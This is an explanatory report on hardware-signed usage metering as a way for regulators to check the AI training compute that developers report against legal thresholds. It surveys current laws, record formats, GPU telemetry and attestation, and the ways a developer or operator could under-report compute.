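# Hardware-signed usage metering as a check on reported training compute

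## Compute thresholds and the figures developers report

Developers train large AI models by running arithmetic on specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of operations, such as multiplications and additions, used to train one model. Several governments have used this number to decide which models are subject to extra legal duties, but any figure they receive comes from the company that trained the model. Hardware-signed usage metering is a proposed way to check this figure. AI chips, or the servers that host them, would record how long they ran or how many operations they performed, tie the records to a customer account and sign them digitally. A regulator could then compare the records with the developer's figure.

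A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second. The legal thresholds are usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A plausible sustained rate for one Nvidia H100 on a training job is 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At that rate, one chip would take almost 800 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would take about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days with 10,000 chips, or 29 days with 100,000.

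### Chips, clusters, accounts and signatures

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used in AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Developers link thousands of accelerators into a cluster, with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Some developers own their clusters, while others rent from a cloud provider through an account, which the provider uses to allocate chips, log their use and bill the customer. One company can hold many accounts, with several providers. Below, the developer trains the model, the operator runs the data center and the verifier checks the claim. The developer and operator may be the same company.

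A digital signature is a short piece of data computed from a document with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the document was true when it was signed.

Hardware-signed usage metering resembles a household electricity meter. The meter is in the customer's home, but the utility supplies and seals it, and a customer who winds it back risks leaving traces. The bill therefore does not depend on the customer's own report of usage. However, the meter counts total kilowatt-hours without recording which appliances used them, and it does not count power from a customer's own generator.

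### Why laws count operations

Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a weapon. Capability is hard to measure, and a developer can measure it properly only once there is a trained model to test. Compute serves as a stand-in because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, gives three further reasons that recur in the literature. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a state can restrict access to advanced chips through export controls and licences. It is also quantifiable, unlike an algorithm or a data set. Beyond these three, compute is roughly known before the model exists, because a developer has to plan a large run and set chips aside for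 it.

Training compute is a crude stand-in for capability. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), in which case the small model's operation count understates the compute used to produce it. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in about twenty months, which is the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Even a perfect meter would not solve these problems with compute thresholds, because it would only establish which side of the threshold a model falls on.

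### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU AI Act sets the lower threshold, at 10^25 floating-point operations. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model whose cumulative training computation exceeds this figure has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider, usually the developer, must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but the figure in the current text is still the original one.

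*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it, and to include the information needed to demonstrate that the threshold has been or will be met. *Recital 112*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's preamble, explains that the deadline is early because providers allocate their computing resources up front. A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models that do pose systemic risk.

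California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Which operations belong in that count is a separate legal question. A company is a "frontier developer" once it has begun training a model that it intends to take past the threshold.

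Frontier developers in California must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, every three months by default, send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The statute specifies the contents of the transparency report in some detail, including the languages the model supports, but developers don't have to state training compute in that report or in any of the other filings.

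New York's RAISE Act copies the definition. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) also sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and so does not yet bind anyone as of December 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state opened its portal on 10 November. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with its names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, and renew it every two years. The law does not list training compute among the contents of this statement or of the transparency reports required by the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026). But the statement must also contain whatever else the responsible office requires. That office is in the Department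 of Financial Services, to which the legislature gave broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York could probably demand the compute figure without a new statute. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which starts in 2027.

The United States no longer has a federal compute-based reporting rule. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training above a set threshold, and required cloud and other infrastructure providers to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. (At full capacity, such a cluster would pass California's threshold in under twelve days.) President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari says the order showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable,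 which seems too strong a conclusion because the rule lasted less than fifteen months. Ansari also acknowledges that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate or complete if a party tried to evade them.

The operation count matters more under some of these rules than others. In the EU, the threshold creates a presumption, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, whatever its training compute. In California and New York, the count is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations creates no frontier-developer duties there, however capable it is.

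### What a regulator can do to check

In the EU, providers notify the European Commission only if they say their training compute is above the threshold. In California and New York, developers apply the threshold themselves, and the state learns the result from whether they file. Regulators therefore often receive no figure, and the error they should worry about is a developer failing to file when required. In this report, "threshold report" means either a stated number or the claim, implied by not filing, that a developer is below the threshold.

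Regulators can use their legal powers against a false threshold report only once they know of it. The Commission may designate a model that nobody notified it about if it "becomes aware" of the model. New York can charge $1,000 a day for false information in a disclosure statement, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the publishing and reporting duties and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. On 17 November 2026 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop for *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) that much of what regulators know about AI risks comes from voluntary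 disclosure or from employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers.

Ansari compares the EU, the US federal order and the United Kingdom, where developers submit to testing by agreement and no compute threshold applies. Ansari concludes that none of them has an independent technical means of verifying that reported training compute is accurate, that developers have disclosed the relevant runs, or that nobody has avoided a threshold by splitting the work. The reporting provisions of California and New York don't provide one either. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors led by Scott Singer describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose and empowers government to verify. They are referring to claims about risks and safety practices, and a company still decides for itself whether it falls under the law.

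California's legislature recognized this difficulty and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. One factor the department lists for this review is external verifiability, meaning whether someone other than the developer could establish that the law covers a given company or model. Of the provisions now in force, this one comes closest to creating an opening for metering.

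Proposals from the autumn of 2026 go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing and verification through all stages of training, and the state is fast-tracking two laws on who may act as an AI auditor. In New York, the bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would bring in state-licensed examiners and let the state limit the computing resources a developer uses for training. Such a cap would need measurement more than any reporting duty does, because the regulator would have to know the running total during training. None of this is law yet, and Congress may act first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws.

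### From measurement to metering

The idea of measuring compute for outsiders' benefit predates the thresholds. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a 2019 workshop, looked for ways AI developers could make claims that others can check. One of its ten recommendations, "high-precision compute measurement", was that one or more laboratories should estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report on whether others could adopt the method. The aim was to make statements about computing power more valuable and easier to compare, though the laboratory would still have done the measuring itself. Another recommendation called for security features in AI accelerators, and metering proposals in effect combine the two.

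Later authors proposed that someone other than the developer measure compute. Egan and Heim's proposal, which Ansari summarises, would have cloud providers track the chip-hours each customer accumulates and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A chip-hour is one accelerator allocated or running for one hour, and converting chip-hours into operations introduces its own errors. The proposal requires little new technology because providers already keep such records for billing, but it does not cover a developer that owns its data center.

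On-chip metering would provide a check on reported training compute by having the accelerator, or a guarded processor next to it, count the operations itself. Some designs would also halt the chip once it had used up an allowance. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, and cites one estimate of 18 months to four years to build it and a further four years before enough of the world's chips would have it. Current accelerators contain counters that track operations, but their makers built them for debugging, and the counters can be accessed through firmware.

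### The argument

Suppose a developer maintains that it trained a model with fewer operations than a threshold, and hands the verifier a set of signed usage records whose total is indeed lower. The records bear out the claim only if five premises hold:

1. The records are authentic. They come from the hardware or provider they name, and nobody falsified the measurement or altered the record afterwards.
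2. They measure the right quantity, which means operations performed, or something that converts into operations with a known error.
3. The work they measure is training, as the rule in question defines it, and belongs to this model.
4. The verifier can join them, so that a split run (one training effort divided over time, accounts, providers or sites) adds up to one total.
5. None are missing. Every chip and every hour that went into the model is in the set.

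These premises imply that the total is the model's training compute, within measurement error, and that the verifier can compare it with the threshold. A signature directly supports only part of the first premise.

Suppose a developer reports 6 × 10^25 operations for a new model, well below California's threshold. The records from its main cloud account add up to that figure, and every signature is valid. If the developer used another 5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning for the model at a second provider, the true total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the report is false, even though every record the verifier has seen is correct.

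Which premises a verifier needs depends on what it is trying to show. To show that a developer exceeded the threshold, it needs authentic records of training on one model that add up to more than the threshold. It does not need the fifth premise, because missing records could only raise the total. To confirm that a developer stayed under the threshold, it does need the fifth premise, including some assurance about chips it may not know exist. In that case it can sometimes do without the third premise. If complete records of everything a company ran total less than 10^26 operations, no model the company trained from scratch can have crossed that threshold, so the verifier does not have to separate training from other work. This shortcut suits small companies, but a large developer can use more than 10^26 operations just answering users' requests.

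## What a signed usage record contains and what it proves

A signed usage record is a digitally signed statement of how much work a piece of hardware did over a stated period, measured in operations, chip-hours or some other unit. The signing key may be in the chip, in the server that hosts it or in the cloud provider's own system. Several other documents resemble a signed usage record, and a verifier who mistakes one of them for it will overestimate the strength of the evidence.

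A billing record shows what a customer owes, and a customer who reserves 1,000 chips for a month but leaves half of them idle still pays for all 1,000. To estimate usage, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers compile allocation logs and billing records for each customer identifier, then multiply the chips' peak rate by their utilization, their active seconds and their number. A provider that cannot measure utilization would assume a default value. If the provider signed the result, it would fit the definition above. But Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of the mechanisms in their paper involve some trust in whoever supplies the documents, who could in principle falsify them.

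An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. A draft standard from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, requires attestations from devices attached to a protected virtual machine. An attestation does not record past use, so it would look the same whether a chip had worked all morning or sat idle. A usage record still depends on attestation, because a count from modified firmware is unreliable.

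A developer's declaration covers a model, whereas a usage record covers hardware, so their figures can differ without anyone lying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the declaration may leave out the repeats.

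### From the counter to the verifier

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) outlines how a chip could sign measurements of its own activity. The chip generates a pair of keys, ideally in a dedicated security module. It keeps the private key and releases the public key before any measurement starts.

A public key alone does not show what kind of device holds the matching private key, since anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop. The chip's maker therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Intel already does this for SGX, its trusted execution environment (a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's administrator). Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* describes a root authority, subordinate authorities that certify processors and platforms, and lists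 of revoked certificates.

Physical labels are a poor substitute for signatures. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to ship servers to China illegally and show inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers. Such a replica could not have signed anything with the original chip's key.

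For each record, the chip reads a counter at the start and end of a period, and the difference is the work done. The counter should be a running total that never resets, so that an operator can't hide a month's work by withholding that month's record. The next reading would still include it. Preventing the owner from resetting or stopping the counter is a chip design problem.

Each record also has a sequence number, one higher than the last. A verifier with records 411 and 413 can tell that 412 is missing, and the readings on either side show how much work it covered, though not for which account. Sequence numbers don't help if the operator stops providing records after 411, because that leaves no gap.

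The chip also needs a clock to date the period, and an operator may be able to tamper with that clock. As an independent check, the verifier publishes a fresh, unpredictable number, and the chip includes it in the record before signing. Whatever the clock showed, the chip must have signed the record after the verifier published the number and before the record arrived. An operator therefore can't submit an old record from a quiet week as if it were new.

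The chip then computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the fields and signs it with the private key. The signed record normally travels to the verifier over the operator's network, so the operator can delay or withhold it but cannot alter it without the verifier noticing.

The verifier checks the certificate against the maker's root key and revocation list, and then checks the signature, the random value and the sequence number. The opening reading must equal the previous record's closing reading. If everything matches, the verifier adds the quantity to the account's total.

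### A sample record

The invented values below describe one accelerator that a provider rents whole to one customer. The provider's system requires one record a day. On the day recorded, the accelerator works for 22 hours at 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

| Field | Sample value | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Accelerator 7F3A-09C2, with the maker's certificate | The signing key belongs to one genuine chip of a known type |
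| Meter firmware | Hash b81e…44 | The meter was running a version that the verifier has, or has not, approved |
| Sequence number | 412 | There should be 411 earlier records |
| Period | 14 September 2026, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC | The work belongs to this day, if the clock is sound |
| Powered time | 86,400 seconds | The chip was on all day |
| Opening reading | 12,330.00 × 10^18 operations | No work is missing since record 411, if that record closed on the same figure |
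| Closing reading | 12,361.68 × 10^18 operations | The meter counted 3.168 × 10^19 operations in the period |
| Account tag | Lease 58-2207 | Someone had assigned the chip to this lease; the provider has to confirm whose it is |
| Verifier's random value | e09b…71, published at 00:00 on 15 September | The chip signed after that moment |
| Signature | 96 bytes | Nobody has changed any field since the chip signed |

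A total of 10^26 operations would take about 3.2 million records like this one, but software could check them quickly. All the conclusions in the table also depend on the private key having stayed in the chip, and the operation count is only as accurate as the counter.

The sample has no field for the model's name or for whether the work was training. A designer could easily add these fields, but the chip would only copy whatever the developer or operator entered. The signature would then show only that someone entered "training", which is no better evidence than the developer's declaration.

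### Precedents in processor metering

Intel has built a usage meter with optional signing into commercial server processors. Its On Demand scheme let customers pay to activate extra features on some Xeon chips. The Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes a file, meter_certificate, from which software can read utilization figures for the activated features. Box (2022), the Intel engineer who submitted the code, wrote that the meter supported consumption-based pricing.

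The published format resembles the sample above in several respects. Intel (2022) lists an inventory number for the processor, a counter for each feature, and a reference counter that tracks how long the processor has been powered up and only increases. The meter certificate's "signature" field contains the letters MTDB, which identify the type of data. The digital signature comes from a separate exchange under SPDM, a standard for authenticating devices. Software obtains the processor's certificate, challenges the processor to show that it has the matching key, and requests a hash of the memory region where the meter certificate is stored, which the processor can sign on request. In 2024 Box proposed a patch series, *platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, to let Linux software carry out this exchange.

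Intel's meter counted time, by default in seconds, and its format had no field for an account. Each counter was 32 bits long, enough to count seconds for 136 years. If it had counted single operations at the rate in the sample record, it would have overflowed in about 11 microseconds, so a meter for AI work needs longer counters or much larger units. TechSpot reported that Intel archived the project's repository in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. NVIDIA (2025) documents the same certificate, challenge and measurement commands that Intel's project used, for attestation of its own devices.

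*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) describes usage records that both the cloud provider and the customer can trust. The system meters small functions that customers upload to a cloud and pay for by the use. Each function runs inside an SGX enclave, an isolated region of memory, next to a timer. When the function finishes, the enclave signs a record of its computing time, memory use and network traffic. The metering slowed standard benchmarks by less than 6.3%.

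*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) counted instructions instead of time. It inserted counting code into programs written in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, so that fast and slow machines would report comparable figures for the same work. This added at most 10% to running time. Both systems ran on ordinary Intel processors and did not meter accelerators.

These designs also assume a dispute over a bill, in which the provider wants a high figure and the customer a low one. In S-FaaS, the provider's operating system can interrupt the timer, which makes the recorded time too short. Alder and colleagues accept this because a provider would only lose money by doing it, and they describe the recorded time as a strict lower bound. A lower bound cannot confirm that a developer stayed below a compute threshold, and in that case the operator may well want the figure to be too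 low.

*VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019), which describes a similar system, explicitly assumes that provider and client will not collude, because their goals conflict. But their goals may coincide when they report to a regulator. The client, here the developer, wants a total under the threshold, and a provider that wants to keep a large customer has little reason to insist on a higher one. The engineering in these systems can be reused for threshold reporting, but their security arguments have to be redone.

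### What each signer can observe

The chip does the computation, so it can count operations, clock cycles and powered-on time. But it has no independent information about who is renting it, what the other chips in the cluster are doing or which model the work belongs to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that security features in chips offer the most transparency into how the chips are used. It also warns that technical problems remain unsolved and that a verifier may not trust the suppliers.

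The host server runs the software that connects customers' jobs to accelerators. It can record which virtual machine had which accelerator and for how long, but it relies on the accelerator's counters for the number of operations. The operator administers the host, so a signature from ordinary host software is no stronger evidence than the operator's own statement. A trusted execution environment on the host, as in the SGX systems, would make the signature stronger evidence.

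The cloud provider has the widest view of usage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that providers have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. They also know which chips they allocated to which account across all their sites. However, many prominent AI companies either run large clouds or partner with companies that do, so a provider that signs a usage record may have a stake in the figure.

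Baker and colleagues also consider separate devices next to the chips, such as network taps and power meters. A verifier could add some of these to existing hardware. The devices could also sign their readings, but they would measure traffic or electricity instead of operations.

The most useful arrangement is probably two signed statements. The chip signs its usage count, the provider signs a log of which lease had the chip at what time, and the verifier matches them by device and period. The provider can still lie about the lease, but the chip's count fixes the total, and the provider has to assign all of it to someone. To cheat, the provider would have to assign work to the wrong account, which is harder to hide if that account's holder can see the records.

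### How an account gets into the record

When a lease begins, the provider's scheduling software loads an account tag into the chip or its host. The chip should then close its current record and open a new one, so that no record covers two leases. It copies the tag into each record and signs it with the other fields. The signature proves that the tag was in place when the chip made the record, but not that it was the correct tag for the lease.

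The customer can help confirm the tag. In S-FaaS, the customer's own function puts a tag in the usage record, such as a hash of the access key sent with a request, so the customer can reject charges for runs that nobody requested. Similarly, a compute meter could require the customer to sign each lease with its own key, which would prevent the provider from charging a developer's training to an uninvolved company. A developer could still use the account of a shell company willing to sign the leases.

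Someone must check who is behind the account. For chip sales, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters collect a high-risk buyer's legal name, registration number, ownership structure, beneficial owners and directors. Cloud providers could collect the same information from large customers. Linking operations to a company therefore means trusting the chipmaker about the key, the cloud provider about the lease, and whoever checked the company's documents about its identity. Showing that several accounts belong to the same owner requires further evidence.

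### Hard cases

If two tenants take turns on one chip, the chip can close a record at each switch. If they run at the same time on different parts of it, a single counter gives only their combined work, and the host's software has to divide it. Tople and colleagues show how attribution can fail even when the measurement is correct. A dishonest operating system can start extra copies of a client's program, or feed it the same input again, and the meter will record real work that the client never ordered. Sharing is a minor problem for compute thresholds because a large training run normally occupies whole chips.

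Resale matters more because the provider's records don't identify the developers who use the chips. If a provider leases 5,000 chips to a reseller, which rents them to developers, every record is correct but has only the reseller's tag. To find the developers, the verifier also needs signed leases from the reseller, and the operations they account for should match the total in the provider's records. If the provider's records show 4 × 10^25 operations for the reseller and the reseller's leases account for 3.1 × 10^25, the reseller has to explain the 9 × 10^24 operations with no known user.

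A company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider and may produce no invoice. It can choose any internal project code as its account tag, and a record signed by its own data center is in effect the company's own declaration. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape oversight by classing its computing as internal use or by failing to identify itself as a customer. The law can require such a company to keep records, but only a signature from the chip, or from a device the company doesn't control, would make them independent evidence.

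A chip that sends nothing for a month may be in a repair shop, or it may be training a model while the operator withholds its records. Sequence numbers can't distinguish these cases while the chip is silent, since a chip that is switched off makes no records and continues from the next number when it returns. Once it reports again, its readings can be used to tell what happened, provided the counter is secure. If the opening operation count and powered time equal the last closing values, the chip was off. If only the powered time has risen, it was idle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a guarded processor alongside the chip that could verify both conditions.

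Until the chip reports again, the verifier has to treat that month's usage as unknown. A month of unreported use by one chip matters little, but 10,000 such chips could together have reached the EU threshold in that time.

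## What today's chips and data centers can already record

Most fields in the sample record already exist in a modern data center. The provider's scheduling system records which lease the chip was assigned to, the chip can sign a statement of its identity and firmware, and monitoring software estimates how busy the chip was. But different parties may control these systems, and the chip's signature does not cover the amount of work it did.

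### Allocation logs and cluster meters

Cloud providers log server allocations so they can bill customers for them. According to Heim and colleagues, providers charge for on-demand servers in units of seconds to hours, and for reserved servers in units of days to months. Customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these logs, but the provider can. No major provider has published its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing usage.

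A verifier can use an allocation log to calculate an upper limit on a customer's computing by multiplying the number of chips by their peak rate and the time allocated. Suppose the chip in the sample record is an H100, which can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A one-day lease then allows at most 8.5 × 10^19 operations. The chip's meter counted only 3.2 × 10^19, but the log would not show that the customer used less than the maximum.

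Providers also measure power and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly, at intervals they choose. Heim and colleagues held six interviews with large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that providers often collect this kind of data. Traffic between servers helps show which servers worked on the same job, and traffic leaving the cluster can suggest that another site took part. Customers can't edit these readings, but they can change how a job uses power or the network, which would probably slow the job somewhat.

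A chip's power draw is a rough guide to the number of operations it performs. Ansari cites BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A chip draws far more power when working than when idle, but the draw does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so a verifier would have to calibrate the readings for each type of device. Other kinds of scientific computing also draw high power for long periods. Ansari notes that no published study gives the rate of false alarms when power readings are used to detect training.

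### Readings from the chip

The basic monitoring interface for Nvidia chips is NVML, a software library that reports power draw, clock speed, temperature, memory use and utilization. Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines utilization as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, was executing. Each reading covers between a sixth of a second and one second. A kernel that uses a small part of the chip counts as much as one that fills it, so utilization does not give the ratio of operations performed to operations possible. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* warns that the figure can also stay high during overhead.

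A second tool, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), reads the chip's performance counters and comes closer to measuring computation. NVIDIA's guide to these readings, *Profiling*, defines tensor activity as the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's tensor cores were active. These cores do most of the matrix arithmetic in AI. Other readings cover memory traffic and the links to other GPUs and to the host. DCGM samples once a second by default and can sample as often as every 100 milliseconds. Each value is an average over the sampling interval.

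A tensor activity of 0.2 can mean that a fifth of the chip's processors worked at full rate throughout, or that all of them did so for a fifth of the time. Both cases involve the same amount of work, so the ambiguity doesn't affect a usage total. But converting the fraction into operations requires knowing the clock speed, the chip's design and the number format. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a test program on an A100 shows tensor activity of about 0.93 while performing about 253 trillion operations per second. On newer chips, DCGM measures 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic separately, which would help with the conversion.

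Sampling can also leave gaps. DCGM Exporter, a program that passes readings to other monitoring software, collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. An NVML utilization figure collected at that interval covers at most one second in thirty. This is probably a fair sample of a steady training job, but a verifier cannot assume that a job was steady. A newer NVML feature, GPM, avoids the problem by measuring the whole interval between two chosen moments. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports four weeks of GPM use on a working cluster, with one-minute sampling and no observed interference with other profiling tools.

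By default, only administrators can read the performance counters, a security restriction described in NVIDIA's *Manage Performance Counters Reference*. Who has administrator access depends on the rental arrangement. When a provider assigns whole GPUs to a customer's virtual machine, the GPU driver runs inside that machine, so the customer controls the software that reads the counters. The provider can still get information from the GPUs through the baseboard management controller, a small processor on the motherboard with its own network connection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists performance counters among the information available this way.

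An administrator can also stop the readings. One DCGM command pauses collection for every GPU that the host's monitoring service covers, leaving the affected readings blank. Developers may do this legitimately, because more detailed profiling tools need the same counters. An honest developer's log will therefore contain gaps, and a verifier can't treat every gap as suspicious. The verifier also can't recover the missing work from later readings, because these activity figures are averages over an interval, not a running total like the one in the sample record.

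AMD's chips provide similar data. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source cluster toolkit Omnia, lists compute-unit and memory-controller utilization for AMD GPUs as percentages. Google Cloud also shows TPU customers how busy the matrix units are, but for Google's own models, the company providing the readings is also the developer.

### What GPU attestation covers

Nvidia's data-center GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU joins a trusted execution environment on the host. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as extending the trust boundary beyond the CPU. Attestation gives users evidence that the GPU is genuine and correctly configured before they send it private data.

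When the GPU starts, it loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. A verifier then sends a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and measurements of its firmware and configuration. Nvidia's verification service, or another one, checks the GPU's certificate and compares the measurements with reference values for approved versions. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the resulting fields. They include the driver and firmware versions and whether the measurements and the random number matched, but not a count of operations or a record of running time.

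Attestation requires the verifier to trust Nvidia. Intel has its own verification service that can check Nvidia's GPUs, and part of it can run on the customer's premises. But Intel's *GPU Attestation* states that even the local verifier relies on Nvidia's service for reference values and certificate status.

### Nvidia's fleet-monitoring service

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced an optional service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The company stressed that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches, and that customers would install the monitoring software themselves. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available free of charge in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

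A software agent on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. These include power, temperature, clock speeds, utilization, memory and errors (NVIDIA, 2026). The agent's code is public, and the agent can't change the server's settings. The service also attests GPUs daily or on demand. NVIDIA says this attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper, although Hopper chips support attestation in confidential computing.

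Version 1.5 of the service introduced signed reports, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. NVIDIA's *Reports* recommends them for regulatory compliance and audits. Each report is an inventory that the customer downloads as a spreadsheet with NVIDIA's digital signature. NVIDIA's *Get inventory report* lists the fields, which include each GPU's identifier, serial number, firmware, location and integrity check result, as well as when the server joined or left the service. No field records hours, utilization or operations.

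The customer can also limit an inventory report to certain sites, groups of machines or dates before Nvidia signs it, so a valid signature doesn't show that the report covers the whole fleet.

Nvidia could probably produce a signed utilization report with little new engineering, since it already has the readings and a signing key. The signature would prove that Nvidia's service received the figures from a software agent on a server the customer administers, but the customer could have falsified them before they were sent. The report would still guard against later changes, because a company that had sent Nvidia its January figures could not quietly revise them in June.

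The table applies these sources to the chip in the sample record, which worked for 22 hours of a 24-hour lease. The chip is again assumed to be an H100.

| Source | What it would show for that day | Who could alter or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's allocation log | Lease 58-2207 had the chip for 24 hours | The provider |
| Server power meter | High draw for 22 hours, low draw for 2 | The operator |
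| NVML utilization | Close to 100% for 22 hours, 0% for 2 | Whoever administers the machine running the driver |
| DCGM tensor activity | Roughly 0.4 for 22 hours, 0 for 2 | The same administrator, who can also pause collection |
| GPU attestation | Genuine chip with approved firmware, whatever the hour | The operator can withhold it but cannot forge it without the chip's key |
| Signed inventory report | The chip belongs to the fleet and has a stated firmware version, but no integrity check, because the service doesn't attest Hopper chips | The customer can leave the machine out |

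Of these readings, only tensor activity could give a verifier a reasonably accurate estimate of the 3.2 × 10^19 operations, and no hardware signature protects it.

### How far to trust the counters

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that the H100 has no built-in sealed logging, which would keep a record of use that the owner could not alter undetected. It also states that a host with administrator privileges can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The paper treats this as a premise and doesn't demonstrate an attack, but the claim is consistent with Nvidia's own documentation, in which the readings pass through software that an administrator controls.

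Confidential computing shuts the host's administrator out of the customer's virtual machine and encrypts its traffic with the GPU, but it also limits the usage data available. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the full confidential mode disables the performance counters because someone watching them could infer what a customer's program was doing. The mode also restricts the management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. According to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, developer profiling tools don't work either on Hopper servers that give one virtual machine eight GPUs in a protected mode.

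Nvidia offers a development mode, CC-DevTools, that keeps the encryption but allows access to the counters. The attestation report shows when this mode is on. A cooperative developer could use it for an audited run, but that would bring back the leak that production mode prevents. In normal production, operators of current Nvidia chips therefore have to choose between the strongest isolation and readings of tensor activity.

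The conflict between measuring a chip's use and keeping the code private may be easier to resolve for a usage meter than for a profiling tool. Tuning code requires readings every second or faster, which can reveal a lot about the code. Daily totals reveal much less and could be enough for a regulator, but current chips have no setting that releases only those totals.

### Timed challenges

Monfared and colleagues propose a way to detect GPU activity without trusting the counters. A verifier sends the GPU a fresh problem and checks both the answer and the time it took. If the chip is busy with another job, the two jobs compete for the same parts and the answer arrives late.

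The four kinds of problem tested include a hash search, a long chain of squarings, and a matrix multiplication. In the hash search, the GPU looks for an input whose hash falls below a target, which it can only find by trial and error, testing many inputs in parallel. The squarings must be done in order, so the time they take is much more predictable than the time for the hash search. The matrix problem multiplies two 32,768 by 32,768 matrices, which loads the tensor cores as AI training does. The verifier can check the product with a quick random test instead of repeating the multiplication.

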